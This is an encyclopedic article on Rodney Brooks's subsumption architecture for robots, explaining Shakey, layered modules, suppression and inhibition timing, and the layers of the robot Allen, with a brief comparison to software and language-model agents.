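# Subsumption architecture: layered control without a central world model, in robots and in software agents

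## The problem the architecture was meant to solve

The subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks introduced at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1980s, organises a robot's control software as a stack of layers that all run at the same time. The bottom layer might only keep the robot from hitting things, and the layer above it might make the robot wander about. A higher layer takes control by overriding signals inside the layers below, which keep running. No part of the system plans for the whole robot or holds a complete description of its surroundings.

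Brooks (1985), *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, demonstrated the scheme on a detailed simulation. By March 1986, when the journal version appeared under the same title (Brooks, 1986), the scheme was controlling a real robot that wandered around laboratory areas and computer rooms. Brooks was reacting against a design that builders of mobile robots had followed since the late 1960s.

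### Sense, model, plan, act

Builders using the older approach split the control problem into some or all of five jobs: sensing, turning the sensor data into a model of the world, planning, carrying out the plan, and controlling the motors. The jobs formed a chain from sensor readings to motor commands, with each program passing its result to the next. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, named this the sense-model-plan-act framework. Until about 1985, according to *On Three-Layer Architectures* by Erann Gat, a roboticist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, researchers worked almost exclusively on planning and world modelling. Gat compares carrying out a plan to running a computer program, which is easy next to writing one.

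The best-known robot of this kind is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive whiskers. It communicated by radio with a large computer that ran most of its software. The world model was at the centre of that software. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes it as a global data structure that the other routines could read and change. It held statements in formal logic, such as that the robot was at certain coordinates, that a box was in a particular room, or that a doorway was clear. *Research and Applications* (Raphael, Duda and colleagues), SRI's report on the year to October 1971, lists 170 such statements for one set of planned experiments, a large number by the standards of earlier problem-solving programs.

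In one of those experiments, an operator types a request, in English, to block the doorway between two rooms with a particular box. A language program translates the sentence into a logical formula that should become true and passes it to the planner, STRIPS. STRIPS has a list of the robot's available actions, each with the conditions it requires and the statements it makes false or true. Going through a door, for instance, requires the robot to be next to the door and the door to be clear on both sides. The action removes from the model the statement that the robot is in the old room and adds one placing it in the new room. STRIPS tries sequences of these changes on the model until it finds one that makes the formula true. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), who wrote the program, described this as searching a space of "world models". Shakey starts two doors away, so the plan has five steps: go to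 the first door, go through it, go to the second door, go through it, and push the box into place. The robot starts moving only after the plan is complete.

All this depended on a model accurate enough to plan with, and SRI made the rooms easy to model. The objects were plain blocks and wedges painted red, grey or white. The floor tiles had no visible markings, the lighting almost eliminated shadows, and a dark strip along the foot of each wall gave the camera a clear edge to detect.

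Shakey did use feedback while it acted, though some summaries come close to describing it as a chain of steps without any. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, a retrospective whose contributors include two of the robot's builders, stress that the top layer of the software monitored each plan as the robot carried it out, noticed when something had gone wrong, and replanned from that point. Shakey also had two reflexes, which Nilsson documents. It stopped when its push-bar lost contact with whatever it was pushing, and it would not move while a whisker was touching something. Higher-level programs could switch either reflex off, which looks a little like what Brooks built later. Brooks acknowledged in 1986 that most systems of this type had feedback loops inside their parts.

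The complaint that survives these corrections is that the links depend on one another. Somebody has to build a version of every link before the robot can do anything. A camera program can't move the wheels without a planner, and a planner can't move them without a model. Later improvements are also awkward, because an engineer who changes one link must either keep its connections to its neighbours exactly as they were or change the neighbours too.

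These robots were also very slow, even with the most powerful computers their builders could get. The Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle, moved one metre every ten to fifteen minutes. *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1981) reports several successful 20-metre runs of about five hours each. In the Shakey retrospective, Edward Feigenbaum guesses that Shakey never covered a kilometre in its working life. According to Brooks (1991), most of the computing time went into perception and building the model, and comparatively little into planning or acting. So a better planner would not have helped much. The robots also faced little change while they computed. In some of Shakey's runs a person secretly moved a block, usually once in many hours. The only change the Cart faced was the angle of the sun, and the moving shadows upset its estimate of its own position badly enough to make it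 fail.

### Four requirements

Brooks opened his 1986 article with four requirements for the control system of an autonomous robot: multiple goals, multiple sensors, robustness and extensibility. They suited his aim of building a robot that could survive among people for weeks or months without help. SRI had wanted Shakey to be a test bed for combining the branches of artificial intelligence, so it is not quite fair to count its failure to meet these requirements against it. But they are reasonable requirements for any robot that has to leave the laboratory, and the chain handles all four badly.

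A robot usually has several conflicting goals at once. Brooks's example is a robot inspecting a railway line when it hears a train. Getting off the track now matters far more than inspecting the last ten ties, and the robot must still keep its balance while it gets off. A single planner has to rank these goals before it can produce a plan, and the ranking may be out of date by the time the plan is ready. Gat makes the more general point that planning takes time, and the world can change in the meantime in ways that make the plan useless. One attempted fix, a control language for Moravec's robot, let the programmer write a special handler for each unexpected event that seemed plausible, but this helps only with events the programmer thought of.

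Robots also carry several kinds of sensor, all of which make errors, and the readings often contradict each other. Sonar measures distance fairly well but covers a wide angle, while infrared measures direction precisely but depth very poorly. Often no formula can tell the software when conditions have taken a sensor outside its proper range. In the chain, the modelling link has to reconcile the readings into one description before the planner can start, and its errors affect every later link. Hilare, a French robot of the period, avoided this difficulty by using one type of sensor at a time and ignoring the others even when they were working. Brooks points out that pigeons have more than four independent senses of orientation and seem not to combine them either; one tends to dominate, depending on conditions. Hilare's approach may therefore have been less crude than it sounds, though Brooks's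 point was that a robot need not feed every reading into a central description.

Brooks used "robustness" to mean that a robot should keep behaving sensibly, if less ambitiously, when some sensors fail, when its surroundings change drastically, and ideally when part of its computing hardware breaks. Modules connected in series are poorly suited to this, because if the vision program stops producing output, the planner is left with an old model and the motors with an old plan. Shakey's recovery software did not solve this problem, since it dealt with actions that had gone wrong and relied on working perception to detect them.

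Extensibility, which the 1985 memo called "additivity", depends on computing power. New sensors and abilities need more processing, and if none is available the robot's old abilities slow down relative to the world around it. A builder can use up spare capacity, buy a faster computer or add more processors. Only adding processors is open-ended, and Brooks argued that it usually runs into trouble over memory, because designers try to give every processor equal access to all of it and the cost of the connections soon dominates. A world model that every routine reads and writes, like Shakey's, pushes a designer towards this kind of shared memory. When SRI moved Shakey to a bigger computer, the team redesigned the software from top to bottom, but this is only limited evidence that such systems are hard to extend, because the team also had new ideas to put in.

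### Cutting the problem by behaviour

Brooks drew the old design as a row of vertical slices between the sensors and the motors, divided according to what happens inside the machine. He drew his own as a stack of horizontal slices, each reaching from sensors to motors and defined by what an onlooker would see the machine do. He called each horizontal slice a task-achieving behaviour, meaning a part of the control system that connects sensing to action by itself and produces a recognisable activity, such as avoiding obstacles.

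To decide which slices to build, Brooks wrote down a series of levels of competence. A level of competence is an informal description of what the whole robot should be able to do, in any environment it will meet. The 1986 article has eight:

- Level 0: avoid contact with objects, moving or stationary.
- Level 1: wander about aimlessly without hitting anything.
- Level 2: explore, by spotting distant places that look reachable and heading for them.
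- Level 3: build a map and plan routes from one place to another.
- Level 4: notice changes in the parts of the environment that normally stay put.
- Level 5: reason about the world as a set of identifiable objects, and do tasks that involve particular objects.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world in some desired way.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave, and adjust plans to suit.

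Each level includes the requirements of the earlier levels, so a robot that explores must still not hit things. A layer is the set of modules that takes the robot from one level to the next. The builder makes the layer for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and then never alters it. The next layer can read data from inside the first and override it by suppression, which replaces messages entering a module, or by inhibition, which blocks messages leaving one.

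Brooks later attacked central world models, but his 1986 list of levels includes map building and route planning at level 3. Levels 5 to 7 cover much of what SRI was after with Shakey, whose box-pushing belongs at about level 6. One of the principles in the same article is that map making is "of crucial importance". Gat even reads the article as, at least ostensibly, a compatible extension of the older design, because Brooks conceded that a builder might to some extent still divide a single layer in the traditional way. Gat adds that the layers Brooks actually built look nothing like that, which seems right.

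The dispute in 1986 was mostly about where maps and plans belong. In the chain, the robot cannot move until the maps and plans work. In the stack, the robot already avoids obstacles, wanders and explores before anyone writes the map builder, and the lower layers still produce sensible movement if the map builder turns out to be too slow. The upper levels were still largely unbuilt at the time. Brooks reported a robot that wandered, and he hoped for one that would eventually build maps.

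### World models, reactive systems and agents

Arguments about this architecture often go wrong over the meaning of a few terms, especially "world model", which has two senses. A central world model is a single explicit description of the surroundings, inside the agent, that its other parts consult. Shakey's 170 statements are the standard example. A predictive world model is any information from which one can work out how likely each next state is, given the present state and an action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines this second sense precisely as any approximation of P(s′ | s, a) whose error never exceeds some fixed bound, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The paper distinguishes such a model from a representation of only the current state.

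The term "world model" is still used inconsistently. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that papers can report strong progress on world models and still not be comparable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates models for understanding the present from models for predicting the future, which is close to the distinction here but not identical. Shakey had both kinds. Its logical statements described the present, and its planner's list of what each action makes true and false was a crude predictive model that assumed every action succeeds. A model of the present need not be predictive; a floor plan, for example, doesn't show what happens when a robot pushes a box. Conversely, the definition used by Richens and colleagues does not require the predictive information to be in one place or in a form that anyone could read.

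"Reactive" describes a system that chooses each action from current input, with little or no stored state and no looking ahead. Gat's reasoning is that stored information can fall out of step with the world, a problem that a system storing nothing cannot have. But such a system also forgets useful information. If a robot's sonar misses a wall for a moment, it would help the robot to remember that the wall was there a second ago. Reactivity is a matter of degree, and Brooks's layers are not at the extreme, since their modules can hold some data.

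A software agent is a program that pursues tasks by issuing commands in a software environment and reading the results. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) gave an early version of this definition for programs in the UNIX operating system. It compared commands that move or compress files to a robot's arms, and commands that list a directory's contents to its eyes. A language-model agent is a software agent in which a large language model chooses the actions in a repeated loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a text containing instructions and the user's request, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to run a command. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the text, and sends the text back, repeating this until the model returns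 an answer. Other language-model agents operate a computer through its screen, and the latest ones on general sale mostly work, according to *Computer Using AI is Solved* (Furze, 2026).

Brooks designed for robots with wheels and sonar, working where people walk past. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a direct reply to Brooks, Etzioni (1993) argued that software environments were real enough for studying agents and spared researchers the mechanics of perception and movement. Comparing the two raises two questions. How do layers with no common plan or model produce one sensible course of action, and how many layers can a builder add? And does the scheme still work when the world is a screen or an API, the set of commands that one program offers to others?

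## Modules, wires and the two ways of overriding

Each of Brooks's layers is a small network of modules and wires. A wire carries messages one way, from an output of one module to an input of another, and modules can affect each other in almost no other way. If one layer would send the robot left and another would send it right, a mechanism on a wire has to settle the conflict. Brooks's method for this is simple, but he changed its timing within a few years, and many students learn it with the priorities reversed.

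### Inside one module

A module is a finite state machine, so it is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks added instance variables, which are private storage for data such as a list of numbers. He later called such a module an augmented finite state machine. None of the modules he had written by 1986 needed more than eight states.

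Each input has a buffer with room for one message. A new message overwrites the old one, whether or not the module has read it, so the module always has the latest sonar result. Every module also has an input called reset, and a signal there returns the module to its starting state, NIL, whatever it was doing.

Brooks allowed four kinds of state:

- An output state computes a message from the buffers and variables, sends it on an output line, and moves to a named next state.
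- A side-effect state computes a value in the same way but stores it in an instance variable before moving on.
- A conditional-dispatch state tests the variables and buffers and moves to one of two states, depending on the result.
- An event-dispatch state waits. It has a list of conditions, each paired with a state, and moves when one of them becomes true. The conditions can refer only to the arrival of messages and the passing of time.

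The module that Brooks printed in full, Avoid, has one state of each kind. It steers the robot in roughly the direction that another module supplies, while bending the path around obstacles. Its two inputs are force and heading. Force carries the combined push of the obstacles, computed as if every point that the sonar detects repelled the robot with a strength that falls with the square of the distance. Heading carries the desired direction. Avoid has one output, command, and one instance variable, resultforce.

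1. In NIL, an event dispatch, Avoid waits until a new message has arrived on both inputs. Then it moves to PLAN.
2. In PLAN, a side-effect state, it treats the heading as a pull, adds it to the obstacles' push, and stores the sum in resultforce. It moves to GO.
3. In GO, a conditional dispatch, it tests whether the sum is big enough to bother with. If the resulting motion would take less than a second, Avoid returns to NIL and sends nothing. Otherwise it moves to START.
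4. In START, an output state, it converts the sum into a motor command, sends it, and returns to NIL.

Suppose the heading pulls straight ahead with strength 1, and an obstacle 45 degrees to the left pushes back with strength 0.5. The two forces add up to a pull about 29 degrees to the right, so the robot veers that way and keeps going. If the obstacle were twice as far away, its push would drop to 0.125 and the robot would veer by less than 6 degrees. If a wall directly ahead pushed back with strength 1, the two forces would cancel and Avoid would send no command.

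From the start of each event dispatch, a module records which inputs receive new messages, and the next event dispatch checks that record. A heading that arrives while Avoid is computing therefore still counts. Because Avoid needs a new message on both inputs, it runs at the pace of the slower one. Its usual source of headings, a module called Wander, produced one only every ten seconds or so. By then several force messages had probably arrived, and Avoid used the latest.

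### Messages that never arrive

The modules run at their own pace, and a sender gets no acknowledgement. Brooks wrote that messages went missing "quite often". A newer message may overwrite one that the receiver hasn't read, or another module may be overriding the wire when the message is sent. The receiver may also be in a state that ignores its inputs. For example, the Turn module, which turns the robot, discards every heading it receives until the current motion is over.

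Losing a message hardly matters for sensor readings, because a newer reading soon arrives. But if a module sends a command only once and that message is lost, the robot never carries it out. The 1986 design relied on such single commands, which caused the trouble that led to the change in timing.

The modules also share no memory, so if two of them need the same sonar result, each gets its own copy of the message. Unlike Shakey's global model, this makes it easy to add processors, because each new one needs only a few wires that carry little traffic. But a module can't look up what another is doing. It has to get that information over a wire or work it out from the sensors.

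### Suppression and inhibition

To suppress an input of an existing module, a builder runs a wire to it from a new module. A message on the new wire enters the input as if it had come from the usual source, and blocks messages from that source for a short time afterwards. To inhibit an output, the builder runs the new wire to that output. A message on the wire then blocks all messages from the output for a short time, without substituting its own.

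In the 1986 article, layer 1 overrides layer 0 by suppression. A layer 0 module called Runaway sends commands to the Turn module to move the robot away from anything too close. Avoid, a module in layer 1, sends its own commands to the same input of Turn. While these are in effect, Runaway's commands don't reach the wheels, though Runaway keeps computing and sending them.

A good example of inhibition comes from the six-legged walking robot in Brooks (1989), *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*. One module triggers the lifting of each leg in turn. Another, called prowl, inhibits those triggers except for a short time after the infrared sensors detect movement nearby. The robot stands still until somebody walks past, and then moves forward a little. Prowl doesn't need to send a replacement message, because the robot already stands still when it receives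 no order to lift its legs.

Suppression replaces a module's input with another value, while inhibition blocks a module's output without supplying a new one. Gat describes both as one process, in which a value from one wire overrides the contents of another, named for whether it happens at an input or an output. This is a fair account of the wiring, but it omits that difference. Because one output can feed several modules, inhibiting it cuts off all of them, whereas suppressing an input changes what a single module receives.

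Brooks's 1989 paper also includes a third kind of junction, called defaulting. It works like suppression except that the old wire has priority, so the new module's messages get through only when the old source is sending nothing. A new module can also influence an old one without overriding anything, by sending messages to a register (a storage place inside the old module) that previously held a constant. The walking robot uses this method to steer. A module that detects which side the infrared activity is coming from writes a new limit on how far back the legs on that side swing, and the robot turns towards the person.

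### From one long override to a steady stream

In the 1986 design, the builder fixed the length of each override in the wiring. In Brooks's example, a message from Avoid took over Turn's input for 20.0 units of time, apparently seconds. The override had to be long because a module sent one message per command and then sent nothing more while the robot carried it out.

In *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (1988), Jonathan Connell, a graduate student in the same laboratory, reported a bug in this scheme. He was programming a robot arm to collect soda cans, using 15 modules spread over eight small processors. Suppose a dominant module sends one command and takes over a wire for a period T, but the arm finishes the action long before T is up. If a lower module then sends a command, the command is lost on the blocked wire, even though the arm is free to carry it out. When T runs out, the lower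 module regains access to the wire, but it has already sent its only message. The arm does nothing, although no part has failed. A shorter T would reduce this risk but would also let the lower module interrupt unfinished actions.

Connell solved this by having a module repeat its command for as long as the command applied. A dominant module controls the wire while it keeps sending and loses it when it stops, a rule he called "use it or lose it". Repetition also lets a module correct a command partway through an action if its sensors then have a better view. Brooks adopted the method for the walking robot, crediting Connell, and *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) presented it as the normal form of the architecture.

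By then, the modules' clocks ticked about every 0.04 seconds on most of the robots, and a module could send at most one message per tick on a wire. Each suppression or inhibition lasted two ticks, or 0.08 seconds, because the clocks ran at about the same rate but not in step. If an override had lasted exactly one tick, a slightly late message would have left a gap in which a lower module's command could get through. With two ticks, a message could be almost a full tick late without leaving a gap.

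Suppose a higher and a lower module each send a command every tick to the same motor input, and the higher one suppresses the lower. The lower module's messages fall halfway between the higher one's, and the higher module crashes at 0.09 seconds.

| Time (seconds) | What happens | What the motors receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Higher module sends; override runs to 0.08 | Higher module's command |
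| 0.02 | Lower module sends | Nothing new |
| 0.04 | Higher module sends; override runs to 0.12 | Higher module's command |
| 0.06 | Lower module sends | Nothing new |
| 0.08 | Higher module sends; override runs to 0.16 | Higher module's command |
| 0.09 | Higher module crashes | Nothing new |
| 0.10 | Lower module sends | Nothing new |
| 0.14 | Lower module sends | Nothing new |
| 0.16 | Override ends | Nothing new |
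| 0.18 | Lower module sends | Lower module's command |

The lower module regains the wire 0.07 seconds after the crash, and its next command arrives 0.02 seconds later. The override ends 0.08 seconds after the last message, so it can never outlast the crash by more than that, though the lower module's next command may take up to one more tick to arrive. In the worst case, a robot rolling at half a metre per second would cover about six centimetres before that command arrives. Under the 1986 wiring, a crash just after one of Avoid's commands could have cut Runaway off from the wheels for nearly 20 seconds, long enough for somebody to walk right up to the robot without its moving away.

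If a higher layer crashes, the lower modules keep reading their sensors and sending sensible commands, and those commands get through once the override lapses. Nothing has to detect the crash, decide what to do about it or restart anything. The robot loses the higher layer's behaviour but does not freeze. The scheme resembles the dead man's handle on a train, which cuts the power unless the driver keeps holding it down.

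This protection works only when a module goes silent. A faulty higher module that sends a bad command 25 times a second keeps control indefinitely. Even a module that works as designed can cause this problem if it keeps sending commands for too long. One of Connell's modules, EXCESS, took control of the gripper when the force on it became too high, and reduced the force. Connell had to make EXCESS stop sending commands as soon as the other modules' commands would also reduce the force. Otherwise the hand would have stuck open or closed, because under fixed priorities no lower module could have taken back control.

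Inhibition also ends if the module sending it crashes. If the walking robot's prowl module crashed, the inhibition would lapse within 0.08 seconds, and the robot would start walking whether or not anyone was near. That would be harmless, but if a builder used an inhibiting module to prevent something dangerous, a crash would allow it.

Connell moved longer delays inside the modules, using a timer called a monostable, which switches on when some condition is true and stays on for a set time after the condition was last true. His EXTEND module uses one to push the hand forward while either of two infrared sensors detects an object, and for a moment afterwards, so the hand can chase an object that has slipped out of view. In the 1986 version, a delay like this would have been a number on a junction between two modules. Connell's junctions instead follow one simple rule.

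### The behavior language

The walking robot's full network had 57 augmented finite state machines, and wiring each one by hand left plenty of chances for mistakes. *The Behavior Language; User's Guide* (Brooks, 1990) describes a programming language that groups these machines into behaviours, which are sets of processes with declared inputs and outputs. The programmer writes each process as a rule of the form "whenever this condition holds, do that", and the compiler turns each rule into one augmented finite state machine, so the programmer no longer has to specify the states. The condition can be the arrival of a message, a running monostable, a delay, or a test that the machine repeats every tick.

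Rules in the same behaviour can share registers and monostables, which separate machines could not do before. One example in the guide is a behaviour with two rules and a register called total, which starts at zero. One rule adds each number that arrives on the first input to total, and the other subtracts each number that arrives on the second. Inputs are not shared, because each rule needs its own copy to detect new messages independently. Changing an input in one rule therefore leaves the old value in the others.

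Behaviours do not share registers, and in Brooks's words "one behavior cannot reach inside another". In 1986 a higher layer could tap the internal connections of the layer below wherever the builder found it useful. In the behavior language, wires between behaviours attach only to declared inputs and outputs, so one behaviour can suppress another only at those points. The language keeps suppression, inhibition and defaulting, and an override still lasts two ticks.

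Two other features moved further from the original design. The first, inspired by the work of Pattie Maes at MIT, lets a program switch a whole behaviour on or off. The behaviour computes an activation level, typically 25 times a second, and becomes active when the level reaches a threshold. By default, it then stays active for at least two seconds, which prevents it from flickering on and off. The programmer chooses whether each rule in an inactive behaviour runs as normal, runs with its outputs inhibited, or stops. Stopping a rule breaks with the 1986 principle that lower layers carry on regardless, and the rule may have to catch up when it restarts. Inhibiting its outputs is closer to the original idea.

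The second feature is what Brooks called the hormone system. The program can define named quantities from 0 to 15, which any rule can raise and which fade with time, by default one unit every 12 seconds. Behaviours can use them in computing their activation levels. Brooks described this as a "low bandwidth global communication mechanism", and it seems to be a small exception to the ban on shared memory. It holds far less than Shakey's model of the world, but Brooks evidently found some use for information that reached every behaviour at once. The programs were still tiny, and some ran on processors with only 128 bytes of working memory.

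### Two opposite orders of priority

The textbook version of subsumption is often a list of rules. In *Reactive and Hybrid Architectures*, lecture slides to accompany the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, each behaviour is a simple rule and the behaviours compete for control of the agent. Lower layers "have precedence over layers further up the hierarchy". The main example is a simulated system by Luc Steels, in which vehicles collect rock samples on Mars and bring them back to a mother ship. The ship gives off a radio signal that forms a gradient, so a vehicle can find its way back by travelling towards the stronger signal. The rules for a single vehicle, from the lowest layer to the highest, are:

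1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples and at the base, drop them.
3. If carrying samples and not at the base, travel up the gradient.
4. If there is a sample, pick it up.
5. Otherwise, move at random.

The vehicle carries out the first rule on the list whose condition holds. If it meets a boulder while carrying a sample home, rule 1 takes priority over rule 3 and the vehicle turns aside. Random movement is the highest layer and has the lowest priority.

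In Brooks's wiring the order is reversed. When Avoid (layer 1) and Runaway (layer 0) both send a command to Turn, Avoid's gets through. *Reactive and Hybrid Architectures* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013), a later version of the slides, gives both orders. One slide gives precedence to the lower layers, and a few slides later the description of Brooks's modules includes "higher level behaviours inhibit lower levels". The first statement fits Steels's rules and the second fits Brooks's robots, but a student would have to work that out.

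If the list were turned upside down, with random movement as layer 0, obstacle avoidance at the top and each layer suppressing the ones beneath it, the vehicle would behave exactly as before only as long as every rule worked. In Brooks's method, the builder finishes layer 0 first, and it is the layer that remains when all those above it stop working. With the list upside down, a vehicle that lost its upper layers would wander at random into boulders.

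Brooks needed obstacle avoidance in the bottom layer, even though the upper layers could override it. His robot still avoided obstacles when layer 1 took over, because layer 1's avoid module included the force computed by layer 0 in its own command. Layer 0 also had a separate reflex that stopped the robot when something was directly ahead, and this reflex used a wire that the upper layers left alone. The robot's safety thus depended on the builder accounting for obstacles in each new layer, or at least leaving the right wires untouched.

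In the rule list, the order gives this protection. A badly written rule 4 can waste the vehicle's time, but it can't drive the vehicle into a boulder that rule 1 has detected. The lower-wins order therefore deals better with modules that send bad output, and a builder would want it for rules that veto a software agent's actions. But it chooses one complete action and discards the rest, so while rule 1 is turning the vehicle away from an obstacle, the goal of getting home has no influence on which way it turns. Avoid adds the two forces, so it can bend the robot's path around an obstacle while still making progress towards where it was going.

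The rule list is also harder to extend without changing existing rules, at least in this example. Steels improved the system by having vehicles mark the way to a good site with "radioactive crumbs", like ants' trails. A vehicle carrying samples home drops two crumbs at a time, and one that comes across a trail picks up a crumb and follows the trail away from the ship, so trails to exhausted sites fade. According to Wooldridge and colleagues, the cooperation was close to optimal in simulation. But the change meant rewriting rule 3 and inserting a new rule between 4 and 5, whereas in Brooks's approach a builder never alters a finished layer.

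Some people who built robots with Brooks's order have criticized it. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that "sometimes the low level should override higher levels" and that deciding which of two behaviours was higher could be completely artificial. The defaulting junction partly addresses the first complaint, since it lets the old wire take precedence wherever the builder wants. It doesn't help with the second, because the builder still has to decide at each junction which module should take precedence.

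## Adding layers one at a time

Brooks's method starts with a complete robot that can do very little, and each later layer only adds to it. Allen, the first robot Brooks's group built this way, got as far as a partly finished third layer. Brooks published its wiring in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, so readers can trace what each new layer took from the layers below and what it left running.

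The robot Allen stood about 75 centimetres tall on three wheels and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and two television cameras. *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987) describes a cable connecting it to a Lisp machine (a workstation for programs in the language Lisp), which simulated all of Allen's modules at once. Because the modules shared one computer, Allen could not test Brooks's argument that a builder can keep extending a robot by giving each new layer its own processor.

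### Layer 0: avoiding contact

Layer 0 has six modules. Sonar discards invalid readings and turns the rest into a map showing the direction and distance of obstacles around the robot. Feelforce uses the map to compute a single combined force, as if each obstacle were pushing the robot away. Runaway sends a heading to Turn if that force is large enough. Turn rotates the robot on the spot and then passes the heading to Forward, which drives the robot the required distance.

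Collide reads the same map and sends a halt message to Forward if something is directly ahead. Collide has no information about whether the robot is moving, so it sometimes sends halt messages when the robot is stationary, and these have no effect.

Runaway and Collide make up for each other's weaknesses. Runaway may send the robot away from a person and towards a wall. Collide then stops it short of the wall, and Runaway computes a new heading from there, so escaping may take many short moves. Brooks reported that, because of this pairing, the robot worked with very roughly calibrated sonars and with many different rules for how quickly the push fades with distance.

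With only layer 0 running, Allen found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. Herding is a good test of whether the robot responds to moving things, a problem Brooks said most mobile robot projects had put off indefinitely. It also shows how little the robot did, since nothing in layer 0 directed it to a particular place.

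### Layer 1: wandering, and the sum of forces

Layer 1 adds Wander, which generates random headings, and Avoid, which adjusts them to steer around obstacles. It needs two connections to layer 0. Avoid receives a copy of Feelforce's output through one, so layer 1 does no sonar processing of its own, and suppresses Turn's input through the other. Layer 0 keeps running in full, so Runaway's headings reach Turn whenever Avoid's override has lapsed, and Collide can still stop the robot.

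Avoid's sum of pushes and pull fits in one formula. If h is the arrow for the desired heading, and each sonar return i lies at distance dᵢ in the direction of uᵢ, an arrow of length 1, the total force is:

F = h − Σ uᵢ/dᵢ²

Suppose the heading pulls the robot straight ahead with strength 0.8, in invented units, and Avoid ignores any total shorter than 0.5. An obstacle 2 metres to the left returns one echo, which pushes the robot to the right with strength 1/2², or 0.25. Adding a second obstacle straight ahead changes the total as follows.

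| Obstacles | Forward part | Rightward part | Length of total | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m to the left only | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.84 | Moves, about 17 degrees right of straight ahead |
| Same, plus one 2 m ahead | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Moves, about 24 degrees right |
| Same, plus one 1 m ahead | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 | Stops |
| Same, plus one 0.8 m ahead | −0.76 | 0.25 | 0.80 | Turns about 162 degrees right and retreats |

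With the second obstacle 1 metre ahead, the pushes slightly outweigh the pull, but the total is too small to act on. Avoid sends nothing, so the robot finishes its current movement and stands still. Runaway would probably not move it either, because the two obstacles alone push with a strength of only about 1.03. In Brooks's code in the 1985 version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Runaway's threshold was three times Avoid's, which would be 1.5 here.

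With the left-hand obstacle fixed, the robot gets stuck whenever the one ahead is between roughly 0.9 and 1.65 metres away. Avoid only adds up what the sonars have just detected and doesn't search for a way round. Several different situations can add up to almost nothing. Brooks explained in 1985 that without the threshold, distant obstacles would cause the robot to "buzz", making large turns followed by tiny forward movements.

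The rule for the push also matters more here than in layer 0. In the 1985 version, the push fell with the fifth power of distance, so that it would be weak far away and rise steeply close up. Under that rule, an obstacle 2 metres away would push with a strength of only 0.03, and the robot in the example would hardly bend its path until it was much closer.

On the physical robot, layer 1 worked slightly less smoothly than the arithmetic suggests. After a few seconds, Allen would set off in a random direction and overshoot a little, ending up where Runaway reacted and moved it again. Brooks blamed uncalibrated sonars and force rules. The lower layer was correcting the upper layer's mistakes, as it should in this design. He also thought the overshoot could be used to adjust some of the parameters automatically.

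### Layer 2: exploring

Layer 2 was meant to pick out interesting places and go to them. Its Status module collects information that layer 0 already produces about whether Turn and Forward are busy and how far the wheels have turned. When Status has reported the robot idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook starts a search for somewhere to go. Whenlook inhibits Wander, so that the robot doesn't drive off while it is processing pictures, and resets two other modules, Pathplan and Integrate.

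Look then starts the search, waits for a candidate corridor of free space, rejects poor ones, and passes a good one to Pathplan as an angle and a distance. Pathplan sends headings to Avoid, suppressing the random headings from Wander. Because these headings go through Avoid, layer 2 contains no obstacle avoidance of its own. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks gives this as an example of a layer that relies on an earlier one without calling it as a subroutine.

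Avoid may send the robot off Pathplan's heading. Pathplan gets no message about this and has to detect it from Integrate's running total of wheel movement. Suppose the goal is 5 metres ahead and somebody steps in front of the robot, so Avoid sends it 1 metre at 24 degrees to the right. Integrate's total then puts the robot 0.91 metres further forward and 0.41 metres to the right. The goal is now 4.09 metres ahead and 0.41 metres to the left, so Pathplan's next heading is about 6 degrees to the left of the original line. If the wheels slip, Integrate's total is wrong and nothing in the robot corrects it.

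This layer must remember a goal and a running total of movement, so it is less reactive than the others. Brooks later described Allen as almost entirely reactive with a non-reactive layer on top, and thought it important that the reactive and non-reactive parts used the same kind of module.

Whenlook also gets the robot out of the stuck position in the third row of the table. Sometimes a sonar error put the goal on the far side of a wall. The robot would drive towards it until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled, and then sit still, in Brooks's words "defeated by the obstacle". Whenlook would detect that the robot was idle and start a new scan, so no module had to work out that the plan had failed or why. But none of the modules Brooks described keeps a record of failed goals, so if the sonars misread the wall again, the robot would go back to it.

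The 1985 design took control of the robot more crudely. A module called Grabber silenced Wander, Avoid and Runaway while the robot prepared for a new goal, and Brooks acknowledged that the robot could not avoid approaching objects for about two seconds. In the 1986 version, Whenlook inhibits only Wander, so Runaway can still move the robot during a scan, and Integrate records how far it has moved.

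### How well Allen was tested

Brooks first ran the layers on a simulated robot whose turns and forward movements each had a random error of up to 5 percent. A 90-degree turn could be out by 4.5 degrees, which would put the robot about 0.8 metres to one side after 10 metres. The simulated sonar beams could bounce off several walls, and their readings contained noise. Brooks thought anything less realistic would lead to incorrect control programs. With two layers, the simulated robot wandered without hitting anything. With three, it went to two goals in turn, avoiding a square obstacle on the way, and then went back to wandering. It reached the goals only approximately, as expected given its motion errors.

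In that simulation, a special module supplied exact descriptions of the two corridors, so the test covered reaching a place but not finding one. The physical robot had to find its own goals. It was meant to use its cameras, but Brooks had not finished the vision module, so a sonar routine chose the goals instead, usually picking the most distant point in the room. When people walked in front of the robot, it took a detour and still reached its original goal, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles.

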